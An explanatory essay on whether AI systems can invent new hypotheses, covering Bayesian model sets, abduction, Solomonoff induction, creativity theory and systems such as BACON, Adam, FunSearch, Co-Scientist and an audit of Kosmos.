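# Whether AI can invent new hypotheses, and how a planner can tell when its models have run out

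## What is the difference between choosing among hypotheses and inventing one?

A hypothesis is a proposed account of how some part of the world works, definite enough to predict something. "About half of these seeds will sprout" qualifies because planting them could show it to be wrong, while "These seeds are a bit old" is hardly definite enough. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set a similar standard in 1903, when he argued in the lecture passage *Pragmatism* that a hypothesis is admissible only so far as experiment can verify it.

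People select among the hypotheses they have by shifting belief toward those that fit the evidence, and occasionally they invent a new one. Probability theory gives an exact account of selection but no comparable account of invention. This difference matters for any machine that acts on its own hypotheses, because it can weigh the evidence without error and still go wrong if the true hypothesis is not among those it considers.

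A model is a hypothesis written so that it gives a probability to each possible observation. A model set, or hypothesis space, is the collection of hypotheses that a system is weighing at a given time. A planner is a system that chooses actions or experiments by predicting their results with its model set. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a working planner, a program that picks experiments on chemical and biological systems to learn the equations behind them. The planner's beliefs are a finite list of models with a weight on each.

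### Bayes' rule over a finite list

Bayes' rule tells a planner how to change those weights when data arrive. For a model m and data D:

P(m | D) = P(m) × P(D | m) ÷ [the sum of P(m′) × P(D | m′) over every listed model m′]

P(m) is the planner's belief in model m before seeing the data, and P(D | m) is the probability the model gave to what the planner then observed. The rule multiplies these two numbers for each model and divides each product by the total of all the products, so the new beliefs again sum to one.

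Suppose a planner must predict how many seeds from a large packet will germinate. It has three models, with germination rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and initially considers them equally likely. The true rate is 0.35. The planner sows 20 seeds and 7 germinate, which matches the true rate exactly.

| Germination rate | Belief before | Probability of 7 in 20 | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.055 | 0.425 |
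| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.074 | 0.575 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.35 (not listed) | none | 0.184 | none |

The result was two and a half times as probable under the unlisted model as under the best listed one. Had the unlisted model been on the list with an equal share of the starting belief, it would now hold about 59% of the total. Instead it holds none, and no later harvest can change that, because the rule divides a total of one among the listed models only. Listing 0.35 with a starting belief of zero would not help either, since zero times any probability is zero.

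The division also removes information about how badly the models predicted the result as a group. If every model had given the result a probability a thousand times smaller, the last column would be exactly the same. Bayes' rule only compares the models with one another, so a planner that keeps sowing these seeds becomes nearly certain of 0.5, a false value.

### Three grades of newness

The seed planner lacks only a number. This is the mildest kind of novelty, a new parameter value inside a form the planner already uses, and a planner that allowed every rate between 0 and 1 would have included 0.35 from the start. A standard example from enzyme chemistry is the Michaelis–Menten law, one of the laws that Murphy's program has to recover. It gives the speed of a reaction as kEC ÷ (K + C), where E is the amount of enzyme and C is the concentration of the substance it acts on. A chemist who expects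 a new enzyme to obey this law still has to find k and K, whose values may be new to science even though the form of the law is already known.

Building a new structure from known parts takes more than adjusting the numbers in an existing model. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted if the solar system had no further planets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) recounts, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Planets and gravity were already familiar, but the proposal added a body to the model, which no adjustment to the numbers in a seven-planet model could have done. The seed planner could do something similar by supposing that the packet mixes two batches in equal parts, an old one that germinates at 0.2 and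 a fresh one at 0.5.

Sometimes an inquiry needs a concept or variable that does not yet exist. Oxygen is the usual example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* follows the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of it. Before 1774 Antoine Lavoisier suspected that something was wrong with phlogiston theory, which explained burning as the release of a substance, but he could get no further. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each collected the gas, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new kind. Lavoisier's theory of 1777 gave chemists the concept, though in a form no chemist would accept now. It treated oxygen as a "principle of acidity" and the gas as that principle combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Kuhn concluded that nobody can identify a single act or moment of discovery. The philosopher Carl Hempel doubted in 1985 that computers could invent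 new concepts, because a program has only the concepts that its language contains.

These grades blend into one another. Lavoisier's new concept drew on the old one of caloric. Philosophers have similar trouble separating "selective" from "creative" abduction (abduction is reasoning from a puzzling fact to an explanation). A doctor who picks a diagnosis from the known diseases is selecting, and a researcher who describes a new disease is creating, but many cases fall in between, such as a familiar disease with one feature altered. The encyclopedia's entry on discovery leaves open whether anyone can draw a sharp line.

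Whether a hypothesis is new also depends on who is considering it. A doctor who suddenly remembers a rare disease from a textbook has added a hypothesis to the list, and so has invented one in the sense used here. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of explanatory reasoning in language models, defines hypothesis generation just as broadly, from recalling a known pattern to creating an entirely new theory. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes the change as turning an unknown unknown into a known unknown, which experiments can then evaluate. So a report that an AI system "generated a new hypothesis" leaves open how novel the hypothesis was and whether it was new to everyone or only to the system.

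### Discovery and justification

Philosophers have long distinguished finding an idea from defending it. The standard labels, "context of discovery" and "context of justification", come from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He therefore held that the theory of knowledge should study a tidied substitute for thought, which he called, after Rudolf Carnap, its "rational reconstruction". He gave the example of a mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way (discovery) and presents it to the public in another (justification). All the arithmetic in the seed table belongs to justification and doesn't explain how anyone came to think of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

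*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) discusses Paul Hoyningen-Huene's proposal that the real use of Reichenbach's contrast is to separate describing how people reason from judging how well they do it. Most readers have taken the contrast to be simply between conceiving a theory and validating one. Many philosophers added the stronger claim that conceiving a theory is a leap no rule can govern. William Whewell had written in 1840 that no maxims "inevitably lead to discovery", and Karl Popper held that inventing a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor admits of it.

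The stronger claim, which would leave little point in trying to build a machine that invents hypotheses, confuses having a method with having a guarantee of success. From the 1970s on, more philosophers argued that some ways of arriving at ideas are better than others, even though none is certain to produce a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly granted that there is no "discovery machine", meaning a mechanical procedure that derives the right theory from the data. Whewell's remark does not rule out the more modest goal of a fallible procedure that often proposes something worth testing.

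### Abduction, and the best of a bad lot

Peirce thought that the step from a puzzle to a new idea did have a logical form, which he named abduction. *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903) describes it as starting from a surprising fact. If hypothesis A were true, the fact would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. This conclusion is deliberately weak and justifies only investigating A.

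A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of the hypothesis before the inference can begin, and the inference cannot produce the new idea. Harry Frankfurt made this objection in 1958, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* endorses it. Peirce had seen the problem himself. In the same passage he wrote that nobody can conjecture A until its "entire content is already present" in the premise, and he traced the material of new ideas to "the uncontrolled part of the mind", because a series of controlled acts must start somewhere. Yet elsewhere he called abduction the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. Frankfurt considered a more modest reading, in which abduction selects the ideas worth testing from those people already have. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact. The encyclopedia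 replies that far fewer would explain it satisfactorily.

The strength of the objection depends on how new the hypothesis is. If 350 of 1,000 seeds germinate, anyone can divide to get a germination rate of 0.35, and ordinary curve-fitting routinely produces estimates like this. Astronomers could not do a similar calculation from the orbit of Uranus until someone had thought of another planet.

Since Gilbert Harman's work in 1965, philosophers have mostly used "abduction" in a different sense, to mean inference to the best explanation, which is accepting whichever candidate explains the evidence best. Peter Lipton later divided the process into a stage that produces a short list and a stage that picks from it. The second stage only selects, so it carries the same risk as Bayes' rule, that the winner may be what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". There is no reason to assume that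 people are naturally good at getting the true explanation onto their lists. Adding "none of the above", the catch-all, makes a list complete, but the catch-all makes no definite predictions. Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed instead to accept the best candidate only if it is also good enough in its own right. This seems the right kind of repair, because it adds a standard that all the candidates can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has yet supplied the criterion for "good enough".

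AI research also uses "abduction" in both senses. Salimi and colleagues find that some benchmarks for abductive reasoning ask a language model to choose between explanations that someone else wrote, while others ask it to write one. Researchers have used the same collection of short stories, ART, for both tasks. A high score on the first task is evidence only of how well a model chooses between explanations. The survey cites an earlier review that ranks abduction as the easiest kind of reasoning for language models, and another study in which models often struggle with it. Salimi and colleagues attribute such conflicts partly to the loose definition of abduction.

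### Whether the truth is on the list

Statisticians distinguish two situations a planner can be in. A problem is "M-closed" (M stands for the model set) if the analyst assumes that one of the listed models is true, and "M-open" if the truth may lie outside the list. The terms come from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook, which draws a finer distinction. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes their middle category, "M-complete", in which the true model exists but is not on the list, and the analyst can still write down a fuller model to stand in for it. Bernardo and Smith kept "M-open" for problems in which the analyst cannot do even that, because the truth is too complex or because time or expertise is short. Many writers drop the middle category, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) does, and "M-open" has that wider sense here.

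The finer version is hard to apply anyway. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) says that "M-open" has no precise definition and that two reasonable people could classify the same data differently. Its tentative example of a truly M-open problem is to treat the world's great literature as one long string of characters and predict a new great work. Germinating seeds are far from that, because the truth about the packet is a single number that the planner just doesn't know.

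The choice of setting affects what the planner's beliefs mean. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) points out that the M-closed assumption justifies giving each model a probability of being true and weighting its predictions by that probability. Someone who knows that all three germination rates are wrong can hardly believe that one of them has a 57% chance of being right. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* calls this the main objection to Bayesian averaging in M-open problems, but also reports the defence that an average over a rich set of models can come closer to a truth outside the set than any single model does. In the seed example, the averaged prediction after 20 seeds is a rate of about 0.37, which is nearly right although all three models are false. The prediction becomes less accurate as more data shift the weight onto 0.5.

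### Three ways to run out of models

Exhaustion here means that a model set can no longer advance an inquiry. It can happen in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A planner's models may all fail a test. Suppose they predict germination rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 350 of 1,000 seeds germinate. That count is almost twelve standard deviations above what 0.2 predicts and more than nine below what 0.5 predicts, where a standard deviation is the typical size of chance variation. It is even further from what 0.8 predicts. Sowing more seeds would only confirm that all three models are wrong, so the planner needs a hypothesis it does not have.

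The surviving models may also predict the same things wherever the planner looks. Suppose someone adds two models to the seed planner's set, one with a uniform rate of 0.35 and the other an equal mixture of a 0.2 batch and a 0.5 batch. For seeds drawn at random from a large, well-shaken packet, both models give the same probability to every possible count, so a million more seeds would not change the planner's relative belief in them. Sorting the seeds by age and sowing the batches separately would quickly show which model is right. The remedy in such cases is a different experiment, if one exists. None exists for special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory, because the two make the same predictions everywhere. Physicists who prefer relativity do so on other grounds, chiefly its simplicity.

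Rival models may agree because they all omit the same mechanism, so their agreement is easy to mistake for success. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point and describes a system that revises its own set of equations. In one simulated task, the true response levelled off at high inputs, while the system's models assumed a straight line. The two were almost indistinguishable within the range the system had explored, and it found the difference only by running an experiment at an input 2.6 times the upper limit of that range.

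Finally, the source of proposals may run out of new ones. Suppose the seed planner asks a colleague or a language model for a fourth hypothesis and gets "one in two", then "like a fair coin", then 0.2 again. The wording changes, but no new model is added to the set. More seeds or a cleverer experiment would not help, though a different source might. Ma and colleagues' system can report a related problem, "library insufficiency", when the evidence rules out its current equations and new data do not support any revision it can write. In that case, the proposals may differ from one another and still all fail.

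## Is inventing a hypothesis just searching a larger set?

A planner that has run out of models could start again with a larger set. If the set were large enough, it would already contain any hypothesis anyone might invent, and inventing one would only mean finding it. Whether this view of invention is useful depends on how large the set has to be and what guides the search.

### Discovery as problem solving

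Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, wrote that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas" and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". He left the origin of ideas to psychologists and added that his account of testing did not depend on his view of how they arise.

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Herbert Simon (1987) argued that discovery needs no theory of its own, because scientists use the same processes as chess players choosing moves or doctors making diagnoses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scheme behind this claim treats a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of permitted steps, and the "problem space" is everything those steps can reach. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing the next step. It isn't guaranteed to find a solution, but it usually finds one much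 sooner than trying everything would.

Simon and his colleagues wrote a program called BACON that searched numerical data in this way. If two quantities rose together, BACON examined their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it examined their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law. The table shows these rules applied to four planets, where D is a planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's and P is the length of its year in Earth years.

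| Planet | D | P | D ÷ P | D² ÷ P | D³ ÷ P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program takes their ratio, D ÷ P. The ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D² ÷ P. That quantity rises as D ÷ P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³ ÷ P², which is constant. In three steps, it has found Johannes Kepler's third law. Some people can also find the law without knowing what the numbers measure. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people unlabelled data like Kepler's. Four found the law and a fifth came very close.

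These results show that simple search can find a law in well-chosen data. They are weaker evidence about discovery as a whole, because someone had already decided to compare distance and period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Donald Gillies's objection that such a program cannot work out for itself which data are relevant or what form of law to look for. Simon agreed that suitable data have to come first, but answered that scientists also search among possible problems, instruments and ways of representing a phenomenon.

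Simon offered an example from his own work. About half the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. He found that 1 ÷ [i × (i + 1)] gives these fractions for words that occur i times, then looked for a process that would produce the formula. He recognised a related function while leafing through a table of integrals, and arrived at an explanation by picturing a book as growing one word at a time. Each step looks ordinary, as his theory requires. But he was reconstructing the steps more than thirty years later and admitted that his memory was sketchy, so the story is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

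Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, credits Simon with prompting philosophers to look for rational accounts of discovery. Simon's dispute with Popper was partly about the word "logic", which Popper used to mean valid deduction. Mabsout (2015), in *Abduction and economics*, explains that Simon wanted a looser set of norms based on how successful discoverers work, and that Popper's attack on induction does not rule this out. Popper can therefore be right about valid deduction while Simon is right that such norms are useful.

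### A set that contains every computable hypothesis

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff took the idea of a larger set to its limit in the 1960s. His hypotheses are computer programs that print sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode any observations. A program fits the data x if its output begins with x. Solomonoff's prior gives a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind the data is

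M(x) = the sum of 2^−L(p) over every program p whose output begins with x

where L(p) is the length of p, and the sum skips any program that merely extends one already counted. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to every program at once.

Solomonoff proved that if a computable process, possibly one involving chance, generates the data, then the expected squared errors of his method's predictions add up to a finite total, however long the sequence runs. The upper bound on that total is roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the process. If the world is computable, the true hypothesis is already in the set, so there seems to be nothing left to invent.

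No computer can calculate M(x), because that would require determining which programs will ever print x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing their next digit and others run forever without printing it, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can distinguish the two. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. The running total approaches M(x), but the computer can never determine how much is still missing.

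A second argument shows that a predictor covering every computable hypothesis is not itself computable. If a program could calculate Solomonoff's predictions, a small addition would make it print, at every step, whichever digit the predictions made less likely. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the total error should be finite. But the predictions would give every printed digit a probability of at most one half, so the errors would add up without limit. The program therefore cannot exist.

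Any version that runs on a real machine needs a time limit, which excludes some programs. Like the seed planner, the machine then has a limited list of hypotheses, though a much longer one.

### Belonging to a space without being considered

The number of possible formulas soon outgrows what a search can check. Suppose a system writes formulas using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. An expression tree is a diagram of such a formula, with operators at the branching points and leaves at the ends. Each leaf is the amount of enzyme E, the concentration C, or a constant whose value the system fits later. A tree with 5 operators has 6 leaves and can take 42 shapes. Each operator can be any of 4 and each leaf any of 3, which makes 42 × 4^5 × 3^6 = 31,352,832 trees. The last column below assumes that a computer checks a million trees a second.

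| Operators | Expression trees | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 870,912 | under 1 second |
| 5 | 31,352,832 | 31 seconds |
| 10 | about 3 × 10^15 | about 99 years |
| 15 | about 4 × 10^23 | about 14 billion years |

The Michaelis–Menten law, kEC ÷ (K + C), needs only four operators, so a computer could find its form by checking every formula with up to four operators. With fifteen operators, the same method would take about as long as the universe has existed. The table overstates the number of different formulas because it counts equivalent ones, such as E × C and C × E, as separate trees. The method is still impractical for larger formulas, because each further operator multiplies the number of trees by about 40.

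A hypothesis can therefore belong to a space without anyone ever considering it. Wiggins (2006) formalizes this in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* by separating the rules that define a space from the rules for moving through it. Two composers working in the same style may write different music because they move through that style differently. A given method may also be unable to reach some members of a space. For example, a program that could only multiply and divide would never arrive at the sum in the Michaelis–Menten law.

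Calling invention a search is accurate, but it explains little unless we know what guides the search. Simon's heuristics are an attempt to explain this. Solomonoff's prior defines which hypotheses deserve more weight, but it provides no computationally practical way of finding them.

### Exploring a space and changing it

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes exploring a conceptual space from transforming it. A conceptual space is an accepted style of thinking together with the rules that generate its ideas. Exploring the space means using those rules to find new ideas, while transforming it means changing or dropping a rule so that previously impossible ideas become possible. In her example, Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

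One could reply that Kekulé was searching too, in a larger space whose members are sets of rules. Boden attributes this reply to Wiggins. She answers that transformation changes some of the starting rules, while exploration leaves them alone. She concedes that the line is not clear-cut, because even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before. Someone therefore has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

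The two positions are closer than they sound. Wiggins points out that talk of transforming a space makes sense only if there is a larger universe of possibilities. Kekulé's ring was outside the space chemists were using but inside that universe. Similarly, the philosopher Chloé de Canson treats awareness growth as dividing old possibilities more finely. But the distinction matters in practice, because no amount of searching among strings would have produced a ring. Extra computing time helps a system only when its rules allow the answer, and otherwise the rules have to change.

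Wiggins notes that a very hard-to-find member of an existing space may matter more than many transformations of the space's rules. Boden thought computers could already make such transformations, because genetic algorithms alter rules at random and keep the successful variants. She expected machines to have the most trouble combining familiar ideas in interesting ways, because no program in 2009 had an adult's stock of knowledge. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

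### Theory and past data

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that more data will not close the gap between machines and people. They describe AI as backward-looking and imitative because it predicts from past data, whereas people reason from causal theories about what might be possible. People can hold a belief that existing data do not support and then run experiments to produce the missing data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 the record contained many failures, and a forecaster relying on it would have predicted another. The Wright brothers worked out what a flying machine needed, and in 1901 they built a wind tunnel to collect data that nobody yet had.

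Felin and Holweg also compare how machines and children learn language. They estimate that a large language model in early 2024 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years. Children learn far more efficiently by this measure, but that does not settle whether a system that has learned from past text can propose something the text does not contain.

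Felin and Holweg's argument is most persuasive against a program that only continues a pattern. A planner that chooses experiments also produces new data, as Ma and colleagues' system did when it tested inputs far outside the range it had explored. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe programs that designed physics experiments no physicist had found, so a machine's output need not imitate earlier work. Beliefs that go against the data are easy to produce, since a random formula generator can print millions of them, but nearly all are worthless. The Wrights' theory was valuable because they could use it to decide which measurements to make. Felin and Holweg are right to stress this, but a theory used in this way is a very good heuristic, which makes it part of a search. They also claim only that machines cannot "easily" replicate this ability.

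### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists who pick the best theory on their list may still pick a bad one, because the list may leave out better theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that history shows this danger is real. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a fundamental theory without thinking of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported equally well, and their successors then accepted one of those alternatives. Today's scientists probably have the same limitation, so their fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

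One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's account of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the matching parts of the offspring, so the parent's body produces the child's traits. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to consider a common cause, in which parent and child are alike because both grew from hereditary material passed down the family line. Francis Galton and August Weismann developed theories of this kind within a few decades, and in Stanford's view Darwin's evidence would have supported such a theory just as well.

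Michael Devitt objects that scientific methods have improved, so old failures are a poor guide to present ones. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to pursue unusual ideas. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to tell which is larger. Anjan Chakravartty argues that parts of a superseded theory can survive, so scientists may have been right about those parts even though they missed alternatives. For instance, the idea that material particles carry heredity outlived the theory of gemmules. Stanford answers that nobody could have known in 1868 which parts would last. However, Stanford's most detailed cases all come from nineteenth-century work on heredity, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about all of fundamental science.

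These objections weaken the prediction that current theories will be overturned. They do much less to weaken the more modest conclusion that failing to think of an alternative is only weak evidence that none exists. This conclusion applies to any reasoner with a limited list of hypotheses, who cannot judge from the list itself how likely it is that an alternative is missing.

A machine's record can help it estimate how likely it is that the true hypothesis is missing from its list. Researchers can give it 100 problems whose answers they know and count how often the true hypothesis appears among its proposals. If the true hypothesis is missing from 30 lists, then a reasonable probability for the catch-all, "none of these", is about 30% on a similar problem. That figure may well be too low for real research, because problems with known answers tend to be easier and may have appeared in the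 machine's training data. Historians can't run this test on Darwin's generation. Krenn and Champion warn that artificial scientists may leave whole regions of a search space unexplored because of hidden biases in their design. Copies of one program would share those biases, so adding copies may help less than adding a different program or a person.

### New relative to what, and to whom

Boden calls an idea "P-creative" if it is new to one person and "H-creative" if it is new to everyone. Wiggins adds that there are cases in between, since an idea may be new to one society but long known to another. Krenn and Champion mention automated measures of novelty, based on how many bits it takes to encode an item under a current model or how far the item lies from known ones inside a neural network. These measures are also relative, because the result depends on which model or which known items the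 researcher chose.

A workable criterion counts a hypothesis as new to a reasoner if it meets two conditions. No model in the reasoner's current set, whatever values its adjustable numbers take, gives every possible observation the same probability as the hypothesis does, and the reasoner has not already considered and dropped the hypothesis in the same inquiry. The current set holds only what the reasoner is actually weighing, so an idea is not old merely because it appears among Solomonoff's programs. The hypothesis that seeds germinate "like a fair coin" is not new to a planner whose models already include a germination rate of 0.5. The criterion also counts special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory as one hypothesis. A philosopher might dispute this, but it does a planner no harm.

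Anyone who reports a new hypothesis should say what the reasoner would have had to change to reach it and who already knew it.

| Hypothesis | What had to change | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A germination rate of 0.35, added to a list of three rates | One number | The seed planner |
| The Michaelis–Menten law, recovered by a program that can already write such formulas | The list of models, but not the rules for writing them | The program; chemists have had the law since 1913 |
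| Kekulé's benzene ring of 1865 | The rule that carbon atoms form strings | Chemists generally |

The last column is hardest to fill in for language models. A model's training text may already contain the hypothesis, in different words or in another field's literature, without the model's users knowing. They can search the literature for an earlier statement of the idea, but failing to find one only makes it more likely that the idea is new.

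## Have AI systems produced new hypotheses, and how?

AI systems have produced hypotheses that nobody had stated before, and some have held up in a test. Most of these new hypotheses combine familiar parts in a new way. Candidates are now easy to generate, so each method's success depends mainly on how it filters them.

### BACON and Adam

BACON generated formulas by combining earlier ones and filtered them by checking for a constant. It found laws it had not been given, such as Kepler's, but scientists already knew them. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes early symbolic systems in general as rediscovering established laws in carefully prepared domains.

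A 1980 version, BACON.4, could also introduce new variables. Suppose it receives the current through three wires, first with battery A (2, 3 and 5 amperes) and then with battery B (4, 6 and 10 amperes). It has names for the wires and batteries but no numbers describing them. The program gives each wire a number equal to its current with battery A. It then divides every current by its wire's number. The result is always 1 for battery A and 2 for battery B, so it gives the batteries those numbers. Physicists call the wire's number conductance and the battery's number voltage. Neither variable was in the data, which partly answers Hempel's doubt that a program could invent a concept. Hempel could have replied that the program's language of ratios already allowed for both.

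Ross King's first robot scientist was Adam, according to *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), an announcement from Chalmers, the Swedish university where he now works. King's team reported Adam's main results in 2009. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but not which genes code for the enzymes responsible. Adam looked up genes that code for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar genes, and proposed each match as a hypothesis. It then grew yeast strains that lacked the matching gene, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

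Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the results supported 12 of the hypotheses. King's team searched the literature and found that earlier experiments, missing from Adam's database, had already strongly supported six of the 20. The other hypotheses were new, but each had the form "gene G codes for enzyme E", which is the simplest way to build a new structure from known parts.

### Evolving programs

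FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, uses a language model to propose computer programs and an ordinary program to score them. One of its problems concerns lists whose digits are each 0, 1 or 2. A "cap set" is a collection of such lists in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits per list, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would spoil it, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the lists are longer.

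A person starts the search by writing a scoring program and a simple first attempt. For cap sets, the attempt is a function that gives every list a priority. A fixed routine adds lists to a collection in order of priority, skipping any that would break a rule, and the score is the size of the finished collection. FunSearch then shows the language model two of the better functions from its store and asks for an improved version. It runs the new function, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. Several populations of functions evolve separately so that one early success does not take over. From time to time, FunSearch replaces the weaker populations with new ones started from the best functions in the others.

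Among the 6,561 lists of eight digits that use only 0, 1 and 2, FunSearch found a cap set of 512, while the largest previously known had 496. Most of the language model's proposals were useless, but they did little harm because the scoring program caught every failure. The model helped by steering the search toward programs that a competent person might write, since checking every possible program, as in the calculation for expression trees, would have been hopeless.

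The winning programs were also short enough for the team to read and learn from. In a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one program's output, restricted the search to symmetrical solutions and got a better result. A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve (2025), edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the school method takes 64 and the best earlier general method took 49. These results are new structures made of familiar operations, and people chose the problems and how to score the solutions.

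Evolutionary search is less reliable when no exact score exists. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) mentions CodeScientist, which searches over combinations of research articles and blocks of code. It reported 19 discoveries, and reviewers judged six of them at least minimally sound.

### Agents that propose and rank ideas

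Most questions in biology and medicine have no program that can score proposed answers, so Google's Co-Scientist judges hypotheses by tournament. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and one agent (a copy of a language model with its own instructions) reads papers and drafts hypotheses. A second agent looks for errors and for earlier statements of the same idea. A third compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and picks the winners. Other agents then combine or amend the winners before the next round.

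Co-Scientist turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that the first wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400))

A hypothesis rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 about 64% of the time. Its rating rises a little if it wins and falls by more if it loses. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) instead uses a Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records. In that test, 18.4% of the ideas from the paper's new system reached the high-scoring group, compared with 2.6% and 1.3% for two earlier systems.

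Like Bayes' rule, these tournaments only compare hypotheses with one another, so a tournament among 100 false hypotheses still produces a winner. The judge is also usually a language model, which may miss the same flaws as the model that proposed the hypotheses. A high rating is therefore useful for choosing which hypothesis to test first, but it is only weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

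Laboratory experiments have supported some of the winners. Gulluoglu and colleagues cite existing drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and treatments that a system called Robin found for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) adds OriGene, which proposed the genes GPR160 and ARG2 as targets for treating liver and colorectal cancer. Later tests in patient-derived systems supported both targets. Each of these hypotheses connects a known drug or gene with a known disease. Such connections can be valuable, but none required a system to introduce a new kind of cause.

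Their proposals also tend to cluster. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how widely ideas spread within a research area and found an average breadth of 0.554 for AI-generated ideas, 7.5% below the 0.599 for human papers. Using a different language model or agent framework did not close the gap, since ideas from different models had a breadth of 0.570 and ideas from different frameworks 0.572. Gulluoglu and colleagues, summarising what seems to be the same analysis, say that it covered 37,802 ideas and that most of them recombined existing methods. The gap is not large, but it suggests that a planner whose language model has run out of new proposals may gain little by asking a second one.

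### Auditing Kosmos

The Kosmos system alternates between searching the literature and analysing data, in as many as 200 separate agent runs. Its developers reported that independent scientists rated 79.4% of the statements in its reports as accurate. That average is little help in judging whether a report's main hypothesis is true. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked the main hypotheses for three problems in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and tested how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones Kosmos had named.

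The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that helps stop damaged cells from dividing. Nusrat and Nusrat had complete data for only four cell lines, and the correlation was −0.40, opposite to the prediction. About 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. This is unsurprising, because four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be fairer, since four cell lines could hardly settle the matter.

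Kosmos next proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond. OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the response across 16 cell lines, and 34% of random genes did at least as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery and note that researchers don't usually suspect it of a role in radiation response.

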